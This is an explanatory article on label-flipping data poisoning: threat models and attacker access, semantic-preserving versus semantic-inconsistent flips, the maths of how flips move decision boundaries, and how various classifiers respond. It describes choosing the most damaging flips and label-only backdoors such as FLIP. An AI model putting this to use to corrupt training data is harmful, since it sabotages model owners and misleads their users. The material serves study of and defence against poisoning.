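# Label-flipping attacks in machine learning: semantic-preserving and semantic-inconsistent label manipulation

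## What a label flip is and who can make one

A label-flipping attack corrupts a machine-learning model by changing labels in its training data. The attacker leaves the examples themselves unchanged, so a spam email, for instance, keeps its text but is marked as legitimate. A model trained on this data then makes mistakes that its owner may not notice. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with a model's training data rather than the finished model.

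### Learning from labels

Label-flipping attacks target classifiers trained by supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each with an input x and a label y, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A loss function measures the mismatch. A common one, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. Suppose a spam filter gives an email a 0.9 probability of being spam. The loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if the recorded label is "spam", and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, if it is "legitimate".

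The resulting correction to the model also depends on the label. Logistic regression, for example, is a simple classifier that weights each feature of the input and turns the weighted sum into a probability. During training, each example changes the weights in proportion to t − p, where p is the predicted probability of spam and t is 1 for the label "spam" and 0 for "legitimate". For the email above, t − p is +0.1 with the true label and −0.9 with the flipped one, so the flip reverses the correction and makes it nine times as large.

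A trained model divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. For a filter that looked only at the number of links and the number of capital letters in an email, the boundary would be a line on a graph with those two axes. The boundary's position depends on all the training examples together, so an attacker who changes enough of their labels can move it.

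### The formal definition

The clean training set is D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}. The attacker replaces it with D′ = {(x₁, y′₁), …, (xₙ, y′ₙ)}, which has the same inputs but different labels for at most εn examples. The flip budget ε is here a share of the whole set. Each example has only one possible wrong label when there are two classes, but with ten classes the attacker also chooses among nine wrong labels for each flip.

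An attacker with ε = 0.03 can flip 30 labels in a set of 1,000 emails, of which 400 are spam and 600 are legitimate. If the attacker relabels 30 spam emails as legitimate, the text of every email stays the same, but the set now has 370 spam labels and 630 legitimate ones. Those 30 flips are 3% of the whole set but 7.5% of the spam, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. The damage also depends on which emails the attacker picks, and there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 emails out of 1,000.

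An attacker can rarely reach every label, so El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, split the attacker's budget in two. Write access, k, is the share of the data whose labels the attacker could change, and the local budget, b, is the share of those labels that the attacker may flip. The product kb is the overall share of flipped labels. Someone who controls 100 of the 1,000 emails and flips 30% of them makes 30 flips, and so does someone who controls 600 and flips 5%. In their tests on telling handwritten zeros from ones, wider access often did more harm than a larger local budget at the same product. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to contain examples whose flips hurt the model badly. However, the attacker in these experiments sees the model's parameters and chooses new flips in every round of training,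 and a large pool is much less useful to someone who labels a batch of images once and never sees the model.

### What the attacker wants and knows

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which aim to raise the error rate on ordinary inputs in general, from targeted attacks, which aim to cause errors on particular inputs. An indiscriminate attacker would use the 30 flips to make the email filter so unreliable that people switch it off. A targeted attacker would use them on advertisements for one online pharmacy, so that its mail gets through while the filter still works on other mail.

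An attacker can also target a whole class. *AntiFLipper* (2025) proposes a defence for federated learning, in which many participants keep their training data and send model updates to a central server. It gives the usual rule for flipping a class: the attacker chooses a source class s and a target class t, sets y′ = t wherever y = s, and leaves all other labels alone. Applied literally, the rule flips every source-class example the attacker holds, so the overall budget depends on how much of that class malicious participants hold.

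The two goals may require different numbers of flipped labels. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that degrading a model across the board may take a large percentage of poisoned examples, and that the owner can usually detect the damage by monitoring ordinary accuracy figures. For a targeted attack, NIST considers a handful of mislabelled examples effective if the attacker controls the labelling. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi offer some evidence that broad damage doesn't always take a large percentage. They report lower accuracy or unstable training with only 5% of labels altered, but for an attacker who can see the model's gradients, the quantities used to update the model at each training step.

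The attacker's knowledge of the model therefore matters a great deal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none. Grey-box attacks lie between, for instance when the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters. Label flipping works at either extreme. Flipping labels at random requires no knowledge of the model, and NIST lists label flipping as a simple black-box strategy. An attacker with partial knowledge can train a surrogate model on whatever data is available, find the flips that damage it most, and submit those in the hope that they damage the real model too. Cinà and colleagues note that poisoning designed on surrogates has carried over to other models with some success. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also suggest using a surrogate when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the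 model, though they expect this to weaken their attack.

### Who can write labels

Labelling is slow and expensive, so organisations hand much of it to people and systems they do not supervise closely. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe that dataset makers often invite outsiders to take part, whereas ordinary computer security tries to keep them out.

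Crowd workers fit the formal definition almost exactly. A platform shows a worker an image and a fixed list of categories, and the worker can only choose from the list, not alter the image. One dishonest worker labels few examples, but someone who runs many accounts can spread a small number of flips across many apparent contributors. An insider at a data supplier may be in a similar position, with permission to edit labels but no access to the cameras or sensors that produce the inputs. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also include the annotation software, since an intruder who modifies a labelling script can rewrite stored labels without any employee's help.

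Other labels come from a product's users. Each click on "report spam" or "not spam" can become a label for the next version of a filter, and spammers have tried to exploit this against Gmail. Cinà and colleagues describe another case, in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged as Jewish baby strollers to corrupt Google's image search. The extremists supplied the pictures as well as the tags, so they were injecting mislabelled examples rather than changing existing labels, but the case shows how little access a hostile user needs.

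Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, treat a corrupt teacher as a practical threat alongside crowd-sourced annotation. The teacher is the worse threat in one respect, because if it labels the whole dataset, whoever controls it can change every label (k = 1). Teachers also often supply soft labels, which spread probability over several classes instead of naming one. An attacker can then shift a label slightly without replacing it, and Jha, Hayase and Oh found that this made their attack stronger.

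Federated learning gives an attacker the most control. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a participant may control the data and labels on their own device and also the update that the device sends to the server. However, each participant holds only a small share of the data, which limits their reach. A participant who could send any update might still choose to flip labels, partly because a fabricated update may stand out, while flipped labels produce an update through normal training on real inputs. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared the average size of the attacker's gradients with that of honest participants and found ratios between 1.0004 and 1.028 on normalised data. A server that rejected only unusually large updates would accept these.

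### What a label flip is not

Honest labeling mistakes can produce the same data as an attack. A tired annotator who marks a shop's newsletter as spam has changed one label and no inputs, just as an attacker would have. An attacker differs in intent, and a competent one can also choose the examples where wrong labels do the most damage, whereas honest mistakes cluster around confusing cases or careless annotators.

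In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters inputs but leaves their labels the same. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker modifies, and separates these attacks from those that change labels. NIST gives malware detection as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label. The attacker therefore controls the file but not its label, the reverse of a crowd worker's access.

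A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that introduced the idea, the attacker stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The model learned to associate the patch with that class, so it misclassified later images that had the patch. A plain label flip needs no trigger, so the attacker changes only the training labels and does not have to alter anything after training.

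The two categories can overlap, however, because "backdoor" refers to the trained model's behavior and "label flip" to the attacker's method. Jha, Hayase and Oh built a backdoor, called FLIP, by changing only labels. They trained models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data, then searched for labels on the clean images that would lead a new model along the same course of training. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 1,500 flipped labels and every training image untouched, the model classified 99.7% of truck photographs as deer when a faint wave pattern was added to them. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points. The flips affected 3% of the whole set, but 1,297 of them were on trucks, about 26% of that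 class. The attack was much less successful in their replication when the trigger was a nine-pixel patch, reaching 32.4% in a single run, compared with a published 99.9%.

Finally, injection adds new examples to the training set, while a label flip leaves the number of examples unchanged. NIST's definition of label flipping includes generating new examples with incorrect labels, but Cinà and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that modify only the training labels. The narrower sense is more useful for judging risk, because an attacker who can inject examples also chooses their inputs, which gives the attacker considerably more power. Injection also doesn't require a wrong label. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores emails by the words in them, with messages full of words from legitimate mail. These messages were correctly labeled as spam, but training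 on them made the filter count those words against legitimate email.

### Where the idea came from

That study of spam filters is among the earliest work on poisoning, which NIST traces to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. In both cases the attacker added new material to the training data. Cinà and colleagues credit *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) with introducing the label flip as a separate strategy. Nelson had also led the spam-filter study. The 2011 paper examines the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, with a view to its use in spam filtering and intrusion detection. It shows that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert the machine's training. It also proposes a partial remedy, which corrects the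 table of similarities between training examples that the machine uses to compute its boundary.

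## Semantic-preserving and semantic-inconsistent changes: what separates them

A flipped label can still fit its example. Some handwritten digits could pass for a 4 or a 9, and if an attacker changes the label of one from "4" to "9", a careful annotator might have chosen the new label too. Changing the label to "7" instead would contradict the image, and anyone who looked at it could see the mistake.

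### The test of acceptable labels

Let A(x) be the set of labels that a competent annotator would accept for input x. A clear photograph of a truck has A(x) = {truck}, and a handwritten digit that could be read as either 4 or 9 has A(x) = {4, 9}. Suppose an attacker turns a training example (x, y) into (x′, y′) by changing the input, the label or both. The manipulation is semantic-preserving if y′ is in A(x′) and semantic-inconsistent otherwise.

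The test uses the altered input x′ because that is what a reviewer sees and what the model learns from. If someone redraws a 3 as an 8 and leaves the label at "3", the label no longer fits the input, so the manipulation is semantic-inconsistent.

An attacker can pass the test in two ways. In a plausible relabelling, the input stays the same and the label changes to another acceptable one (x′ = x, y′ ≠ y, and y′ is in A(x)). In an input alteration, the input changes but the label stays the same and still fits (x′ ≠ x, y′ = y, and y is in A(x′)). Only plausible relabelling is literally a label flip.

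An attacker can plausibly relabel an input only if it has at least two acceptable labels, and many datasets have few such inputs. If 2% of a set of 10,000 digit images are ambiguous, the attacker has 200 candidates. A flip budget of 5% of the set would allow 500 flips, but at least 300 of them would have to use labels that contradict the image.

The terms "semantic-preserving" and "semantic-inconsistent" are not standard. Researchers usually distinguish clean-label poisoning, where the poisoned examples have labels that look correct, from dirty-label poisoning, where they are mislabelled. Clean-label poisoning normally means altering the inputs, and plausible relabelling has no settled name. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, comes close to describing it. In reviewing an attack that picks the most damaging labels to flip, Qiu suggests that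 the attacker could get past defences by flipping only labels where the change is "not so obvious". That would also include labels that are wrong but hard to catch, which the test classes as semantic-inconsistent.

### Is clean-label poisoning a kind of label flipping?

Most surveys treat semantic-preserving and semantic-inconsistent changes as separate attacks because they classify attacks by what the attacker modifies. Cinà and colleagues reserve "label flip" for attacks that modify only labels and use "clean-label" for attacks that leave the labels unmodified, for instance because human experts assign or check them, so no attack can be both. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), in *Threats to Federated Learning*, divide data poisoning into clean-label and dirty-label attacks. They give label flipping as a common example of a dirty-label attack, in which malicious participants relabel all their 1s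 as 7s. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also lists both targeted and untargeted label flipping as dirty-label.

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, a defence for federated learning, draw the same division one level lower. They split data poisoning into label flipping, data injection and backdoors, then split label flipping into clean-label and dirty-label "variants". However, they also write that a clean-label adversary cannot modify class labels, and they give adding noise to the training samples as an example of such an attack. Read literally, their classification therefore counts some attacks that change no labels as label flipping. This makes little difference to their defence, which is designed to stop the ordinary flip of a source class to a target class.

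Sameera K. M. and colleagues don't argue for their usage, but one type of clean-label attack, the feature collision, gives it some support. In this attack, the attacker alters images of one class until the model represents them almost as it represents a chosen image from another class. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the altered images still look correctly labelled to a person. As inputs to the network's final layer, though, they resemble mislabelled copies of the chosen image, much like those a label flip would produce.

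Federated learning offers another argument for grouping altered inputs and altered labels under one heading, which may be convenient for someone defending the server. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) points out that participants never share their data, so an attacker need not worry about whether poisoned examples would pass an inspection. The server receives only a model update, which doesn't show whether the attacker changed inputs or labels.

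Some attacks combine the two methods. *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes a common approach in which the attacker takes real training examples, flips their labels, and adjusts their features to do more harm. The attacker optimises only the features because class labels are discrete and cannot be adjusted in small steps.

The case for keeping the terms separate is stronger, mainly because the attacks need different access. A crowd worker can change labels but not images, while someone who posts pictures online for a dataset builder to collect may be able to change only the images. Securing the labelling process would stop the crowd worker but not the altered pictures, so a risk assessment that treated both attacks as "label flipping" could easily miss the pictures. The attacks do resemble each other inside the network, but that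 resemblance depends on how a particular model represents images and is not a property of the training data.

Two other uses of "label-flipping" and "clean-label" may confuse someone reading several papers. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) uses "label-flipping" for an attack that inserts a trigger into a text and also gives it the wrong label. Its clean-label attack inserts the trigger into a text that already has the label the attacker wants, so both attacks change the input. *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* (2022) describes clean-label poisoning as a backdoor attack that adds malicious data instead of changing existing data.

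Even a single survey can use several definitions. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write at different points that clean-label poisons keep their original labels, their plausible labels and their correct labels. For a clear photograph with an accurate label, these are the same. They come apart elsewhere:

- The ambiguous digit relabelled from "4" to "9" has a plausible label but not its original one.
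- The 3 redrawn as an 8 has its original label but not a plausible one.
- A photograph that an honest annotator mislabelled years ago has an original label that was never correct.

The test of acceptable labels asks only for plausibility, which is all that a reviewer without access to the dataset's history can judge.

Qiu and *BadLabel* (2023) both cite a 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues as an early label-flipping attack on spam filters, but their descriptions put it in different categories. According to *BadLabel*, the attackers labeled legitimate emails "spam", so the labels contradict the emails. Qiu describes attack emails that carried a spam label and had harmless words added to their text. In that version the label is accurate, so nobody has flipped anything and the attack is semantic-preserving. Qiu's description matches the attack on SpamBayes that Nelson and colleagues had published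 two years earlier.

### Clean labels and clean samples

Qiu also observes that a sample with a clean label may not itself be clean. The survey shows a handwritten 0 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, in its original form and after 120, 1,200 and 12,000 rounds of adversarial alteration. The noise becomes obvious, but people still read the digit as 0. A(x′) is therefore still {0}, and all three alterations are semantic-preserving by the test above. A reviewer might still notice that the images look strange and discard them.

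Qiu therefore proposes a stricter standard. A sample is clean only if making it meets three conditions:

1. The attacker needs no control over the labelling.
2. A human labeller would give the sample the label that it carries.
3. The sample contains no feature information taken from a particular target.

Only condition 2 concerns meaning, and it is close to a test of whether y′ is in A(x′). But it assumes that each sample has a single human label. Two people may read the ambiguous digit differently, so whether the sample passes depends on who labels it. Using a set of acceptable labels avoids this problem.

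The other two conditions concern how the attacker made the sample. Plausible relabelling fails condition 1 even when every resulting label is defensible, because it changes the labels. An image with a faint overlay of the attacker's target passes conditions 1 and 2 but fails condition 3. Among the clean-label attacks in the survey, Qiu finds only one that leaves its samples entirely unmodified. It changes the order of the training examples, and it lowered test accuracy by up to 64%. The acceptable-labels test does not apply to that attack, because the attack changes no inputs or labels.

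### Hard cases

Writing A(x) = {4, 9} for a digit that looks like something between a 4 and a 9 is easier than deciding when a label belongs in the set. Suppose 68 of 100 annotators choose "4", 30 choose "9" and two choose "7". One could require a minimum share of annotators for each label. A threshold of 10% admits both "4" and "9", while a threshold of 50% admits only "4" and makes the flip to "9" semantic-inconsistent. The wording of the question also matters, because some of the 68 might agree that the digit could be a 9 if someone suggested it. Any study that used the distinction would have to fix both the question and the threshold in advance.

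The test also applies to only one example at a time. If an attacker relabels every ambiguous 4 as a 9, each image still has an acceptable label, but an honestly labeled set would have contained a mixture of 4s and 9s. That shift in proportions can move the decision boundary.

Labelling a husky "wolf" is a semantic-inconsistent change if the photograph is clear, because a competent annotator would reject the label. Huskies look like wolves, so a tired annotator might confuse them. This resemblance makes the wrong label harder to catch, but it doesn't make it acceptable. If the image shows a blurred grey animal in falling snow, A(x) could contain both labels.

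Whether a change is semantic-preserving also depends on the list of permitted classes. If the list contains both "dog" and "husky", changing one to the other is semantic-preserving, although it makes the label more or less specific.

**A newsletter that some users call spam.** One subscriber reads a shop's newsletter every week, and another has tried for months to stop receiving it. If a filter serves one person, the acceptable label depends on that person, so A(x) would need to as well, but for a shared filter both labels are acceptable. A rival shop could then open hundreds of accounts and report the newsletter as spam, and any one of those reports could have come from a real customer. The reports are malicious because of who sent them and why, which the training example doesn't include.

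Suppose an attacker relabels an X-ray with a hairline fracture as "normal". A crowd worker would probably accept the label, but a radiologist would not. The change is semantic-inconsistent because the definition refers to a competent annotator. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) set a similar standard in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, where they describe clean-label data as appearing correctly labelled to "an expert observer".

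However, the person who checks the dataset may not be an expert, and a label can contradict the content without anyone on the project being able to tell. The problem is worse when the data are not images or text. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that read labelled rows of a table when they make a prediction. The attacker relabels some malicious rows as benign and leaves their feature values alone, which the paper calls "the simplest dirty-label context baseline". Few people could tell from a row of numbers that "benign" was wrong, though an analyst with the right tools might. A(x) has to mean the labels that analyst would accept, because otherwise almost any label on such data would count as plausible.

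If an attacker relabels every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, the decision boundary does not move, even though every label in the set now contradicts its image.

Logistic regression shows why. It computes a weighted sum of the features x, z = w·x + b, with weights w and a constant b, and gives "dog" the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a dog photograph with z = 2, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If we swap the label to "cat" and reverse the signs of w and b, z becomes −2, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.12, and "cat" gets 0.88, so the loss is again 0.13. The loss is likewise unchanged for every other example, so the best parameters for the swapped data are the original w and b with their signs reversed. The boundary, w·x + b = 0, is therefore the same for both datasets.

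If an attacker swaps every label in a two-class training set, the decision boundary stays in place and only the names of the two regions change. A model that classified 95% of clean test images correctly now classifies about 5% correctly, and its owner could repair it by swapping the names back. Semantic inconsistency therefore describes individual labels, and we can't determine how far the boundary has moved from the share of inconsistent labels by itself.

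The same reasoning applies to more than two classes. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious participants replace each label with the next one, y′ = (y + 1) mod N, where N is the number of classes. With ten digits, 0 becomes 1 and 9 becomes 0. If all participants did this, the model could learn the same ten regions with shifted labels. Because only some of them do, the server combines updates trained on conflicting labels, which can distort the regions themselves.

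*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls a label-flipping attack "static" if the rule for changing labels ignores the features, and "dynamic" if it depends on them. A static rule that turns every 4 into a 9 produces mostly labels that contradict the image and, by accident, a few plausible ones. An attacker who wants only plausible labels usually needs a dynamic rule, because a person or program has to examine each image first. A static rule is enough when the class list contains near-duplicates such as "sofa" and "couch".

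### Separate from the aim and from the choice of examples

Whether a label fits its input is separate from whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate, and from how the attacker picks examples. *PACOL* (2023), a study of attacks on models that learn tasks one after another, makes the usual distinction between random flips, which change the labels of examples drawn by chance, and adversarial flips, which change the labels of examples where a flip is expected to do the most damage. All eight combinations of these three properties are possible, as this table shows for handwritten digits.

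| Aim and choice of examples | New label is acceptable | New label contradicts the image |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate, random | Draw ambiguous digits by chance and give each its other plausible label | Draw clear digits by chance and give each a wrong label |
| Indiscriminate, adversarial | Relabel the ambiguous digits that raise overall error most | Relabel the clear digits that raise overall error most |
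| Targeted, random | Draw ambiguous 4s by chance and label them "9" | Draw clear 4s by chance and label them "9" |
| Targeted, adversarial | Label as "9" the ambiguous 4s that do most to make the model misread other 4s | Label as "9" the clear 4s that do most to make the model misread other 4s |

Surveys sometimes conflate whether an attack is clean-label with whether it is targeted. Xiong and colleagues describe clean-label attacks as targeted, meant to misclassify one specific test input, but all six clean-label attacks in Qiu's comparison are indiscriminate. Both surveys describe real attacks, and they probably disagree because they covered different papers.

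The terms for an attack's aim also vary. Sameera K. M. and colleagues define a "semi-targeted" attack as one that makes the model mistake a source class for a chosen target class, but they call the same aim "targeted" when describing the flips their own defence must stop.

### Can the distance between class names replace A(x)?

Establishing A(x) requires a person to judge every input. It would take less work to measure how close two class names are in meaning and treat a flip between close names as semantic-preserving. Software can measure this closeness with embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for related words.

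Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CrACK*, use such a measure in an attack on image-analysis systems built from several models. It takes place when the system is in use and poisons no training data, but its method of choosing labels would work equally well for a flip. They represent each class name with CLIP, a model that places text and images in a shared numerical space, and define the distance between classes c and c′ as

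D(c, c′) = 1 − cos(e_c, e_c′),

where e_c is the embedding of the name and the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The attack goes through the classes in order and gives each the most distant name not yet taken. It then replaces every predicted label accordingly.

Liu and colleagues describe the result as steering each prediction towards its most distant class, but the rule that no name may be used twice can prevent this. Suppose there are three classes, with distances of 0.30 between cat and truck, 0.28 between dog and truck, and 0.08 between cat and dog. If cat is assigned first, cat images are labelled "truck". Dog images must then be labelled "cat", their nearest class, and truck images are labelled "dog". The label "cat" is much closer in meaning to a photograph of a dog than "truck" is to a photograph of a cat, but a competent annotator would reject both labels as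 wrong.

The larger difficulty is that D compares classes, while A(x) depends on the individual input. The distance between "husky" and "wolf" is the same for every photograph. Suppose an attacker relabels 1,000 husky photographs as "wolf", and 40 of them are so unclear that "wolf" is acceptable. A threshold loose enough to allow the pair would classify all 1,000 flips as semantic-preserving, which is incorrect for 960 of them. A stricter threshold would classify them all as semantic-inconsistent, which is incorrect for the other 40. With only two classes, there is a single distance, so D cannot distinguish between flips at all.

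Label names can also make two classes seem more or less compatible than they are for a given input. An embedding learned from text may place "benign" and "malignant" close together because they occur in the same kinds of sentence, but only one of them can be correct for a clear scan. "Cat" and "truck" are far apart, yet a photograph of a cat asleep on a truck could reasonably carry either label. The words "four" and "nine" don't show that people sometimes write the two digits alike.

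Distances based on the data avoid this last problem. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) reports an attack that averages the features of each class to find its centre, then changes the victim class's labels to the class with the nearest centre. Such a measure could capture the similar shapes of 4 and 9. But it is designed to find the class that the model will most easily confuse with the victim, and it still assigns the same new label to every example in the victim class.

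Class distances are more useful for deciding which images to review first. Ambiguous images are more likely between husky and wolf than between husky and teapot, so a reviewer with limited time might start with husky and wolf. For a particular image, asking several people is more direct, but it can miss a plausible label. If each of twenty annotators independently has a 10% chance of choosing a label, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of them will choose it.

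## How labels that contradict the content move the decision boundary

Random flips within a class mostly produce labels that contradict the content. For an ideal learner with unlimited data, the effect of these flips depends on how the attacker divides them between the classes, so flipping 20% of all labels can either do no harm or raise the error rate by almost half.

### The boundary for an ideal learner

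Let η(x) be the probability that an input x truly belongs to class 1 rather than class 0. A classifier that knew η would make the fewest mistakes by choosing class 1 wherever η(x) is at least 1/2, so the ideal boundary lies where η(x) = 1/2. Suppose the attacker now flips a share ρ₁ of the class 1 labels and a share ρ₀ of the class 0 labels, drawing the examples by chance within each class. An example can end up with the label 1 in two ways. Either it belonged to class 1 and kept its label, which has probability (1 − ρ₁)η(x), or it belonged to class 0 and the attacker flipped it, which has probability ρ₀(1 − η(x)). The probability that the recorded label is 1 is therefore

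η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁)η(x) + ρ₀(1 − η(x)).

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the same formula for the more general case in which ρ₀ and ρ₁ vary with x. A learner trained on the flipped labels estimates η̃ instead of η and puts its boundary where η̃(x) = 1/2. Collecting the terms in η gives (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)η(x) + ρ₀ = 1/2, so the new boundary lies where

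η(x) = (1/2 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

This holds as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1. If the sum is 1, η̃ is the same for every input and the labels contain no information. If it is above 1, the learner reverses the two sides of the boundary, as in the complete swap of cats and dogs, where both shares are 1.

If the attacker flips the same share of labels in each class, the threshold on the true probability of class 1 stays at 1/2. Unequal shares move the boundary into the region of the class that lost the larger share of its labels. If the attacker flips only a share ρ₁ of class 1's labels, the threshold becomes 0.5/(1 − ρ₁), which reaches 1 when ρ₁ is one half. Beyond that point, even an input that certainly belongs to class 1 is more likely to be labeled 0, so the ideal learner never predicts class 1.

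### Two overlapping classes

Suppose each example is a single number x. Class 0 follows a normal distribution centred at −1, class 1 follows one centred at +1, both have variance 1, and the classes are equally common. Then the probability of class 1 given x is η(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ). The ideal boundary is at x = 0, and 15.9% of each class falls on the wrong side of it.

If the attacker flips 40% of class 1, which is 20% of the whole set, the threshold rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The boundary moves to the point where 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) = 0.5/0.6, which is x = ½ ln 5, or about 0.80. The learner then misclassifies 42.3% of class 1 and 3.6% of class 0, so its overall error rises from 15.9% to about 22.9%.

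If the attacker flips 40% of both classes, the budget doubles but the ideal boundary stays at 0. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the reason. With the same share ρ flipped in each class,

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − 1/2),

so η̃ is above 1/2 exactly where η is. However, the factor 1 − 2ρ is only 0.2 here, which means that the labels point towards the correct class a fifth as strongly as before. At x = 1, about 88% of clean labels are 1, but only 58% are after the flips.

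The weaker signal matters because real training sets are finite. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the k training examples closest to a new input. With 25 neighbours very close to x = 1, the vote is wrong about once in a million times on clean labels and about 22% of the time on the flipped ones. Cannings and colleagues show that, under certain smoothness conditions, flipping both classes at the same rate ρ multiplies the part of the excess error caused by random variation by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 25 in this case. The classifier still approaches the ideal error for any ρ below 1/2 as the training set grows, provided k grows with it at a suitable rate.

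Label flips also make it harder to compare finished classifiers. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random flips at the same rate ρ in both classes preserve the expected ranking of classifiers, because a classifier with true error R has an expected error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R on the flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the true errors of 15.9% and 22.9% for boundaries at 0 and 0.80 become 43.2% and 44.6%. A developer who compared the two on 1,000 examples labeled this way would choose the worse one about 16% of the time, but would almost never do so with clean labels.

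These results come from research on label noise, but they also apply to an attacker who picks examples at random within each class. They don't cover attackers who choose the most damaging examples or concentrate their flips near the boundary.

An owner who knew what share of each class's labels was flipped could undo the shift. After the attack on class 1 alone, inputs with η = 1/2 have η̃ = 0.3, so predicting class 1 whenever the learned probability exceeds 0.3 restores the boundary at x = 0. This works because the flips preserve the ranking of inputs by their probability of being class 1. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) notes that each threshold on the flipped data corresponds to one on the clean data.

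Owners rarely know the flip shares, though. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that recovering the ideal classifier without them is possible only when there are two equally common classes. In that case, the correct cut-off is the share of training examples labelled 1 (30% here), which the owner can count.

The boundary moves only where the classes overlap. If every input clearly belongs to one class, η is always 0 or 1, and raising the threshold to 0.83 changes no predictions. Diochnos shows a related result for problems where some available classifier matches the true labels exactly. If an adversary gets random chances to flip labels and can decline some of them, for instance by sparing class 0, learning requires no more examples than it does under purely random flips.

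### How linear models, neighbours and forests respond

A linear model has one flat boundary for the whole input space, so a single wrong label can change predictions everywhere. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which adding one mislabelled point shifts the entire boundary of a classifier such as logistic regression.

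Mislabelled points far from the decision boundary move it the most. In the example with two normal classes, an input at x = 3 has a 99.75% chance of belonging to class 1. During training, the point's contribution to the logistic regression update is proportional to 0.0025 if the label is right and 0.9975 if it is wrong, so it takes about 400 correct labels at that point to cancel one flip.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another linear method, estimates the mean of each class and a common spread, then computes the boundary as if both classes were normally distributed. After the attacker flips 40% of class 1, the examples labelled 0 are a mixture of the two true classes, but LDA treats them as one normal distribution. Even with unlimited data, LDA puts the boundary at 1.22 and has an error of 30.0%, compared with 0.80 and 22.9% for the ideal learner.

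Flipping the same share of labels in each class can also make LDA less accurate when one class is rarer than the other. Cannings and colleagues tested this with classes that make up 90% and 10% of the data, flipping 30% of the labels in each. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines with curved boundaries did relatively well, especially with large samples, but LDA's error stayed above the ideal classifier's 7.0% however much data it was trained on. Their formula shows that LDA's error approaches about 8.6% as the sample grows. The gap is much larger in the rare class, where LDA misses 84% of examples and the ideal classifier misses 54%.

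When a classifier copies the label of the single nearest training example, a flipped label affects only the area around it, but every prediction in that area is wrong. Wyner and colleagues spread 400 training points evenly over a square and gave 80 randomly chosen points the minority label. The best rule is to predict the majority label everywhere. The nearest-neighbour classifier predicted it on only 79% of the square, with wrong predictions around the 80 points, while a random forest predicted it on 94%.

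A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random resample of the data, and takes a majority vote. Every tree in this experiment fitted its own sample perfectly, including the wrong labels. But the wrong predictions tended to form thin strips that differed from tree to tree, so the vote removed most of them. The forest still misclassifies the mislabelled training points themselves, because each one appears in about 63% of the resamples. A model can therefore reproduce nearly every flipped label in its training set and still classify most new inputs correctly.

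### Networks that memorise random labels

Neural networks can also fit labels that are unrelated to the content. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random draw from its ten classes. A small version of Inception, a standard image classifier, reached 100% accuracy on these training labels but 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger version fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Because the labels were random, the networks must have memorised them.

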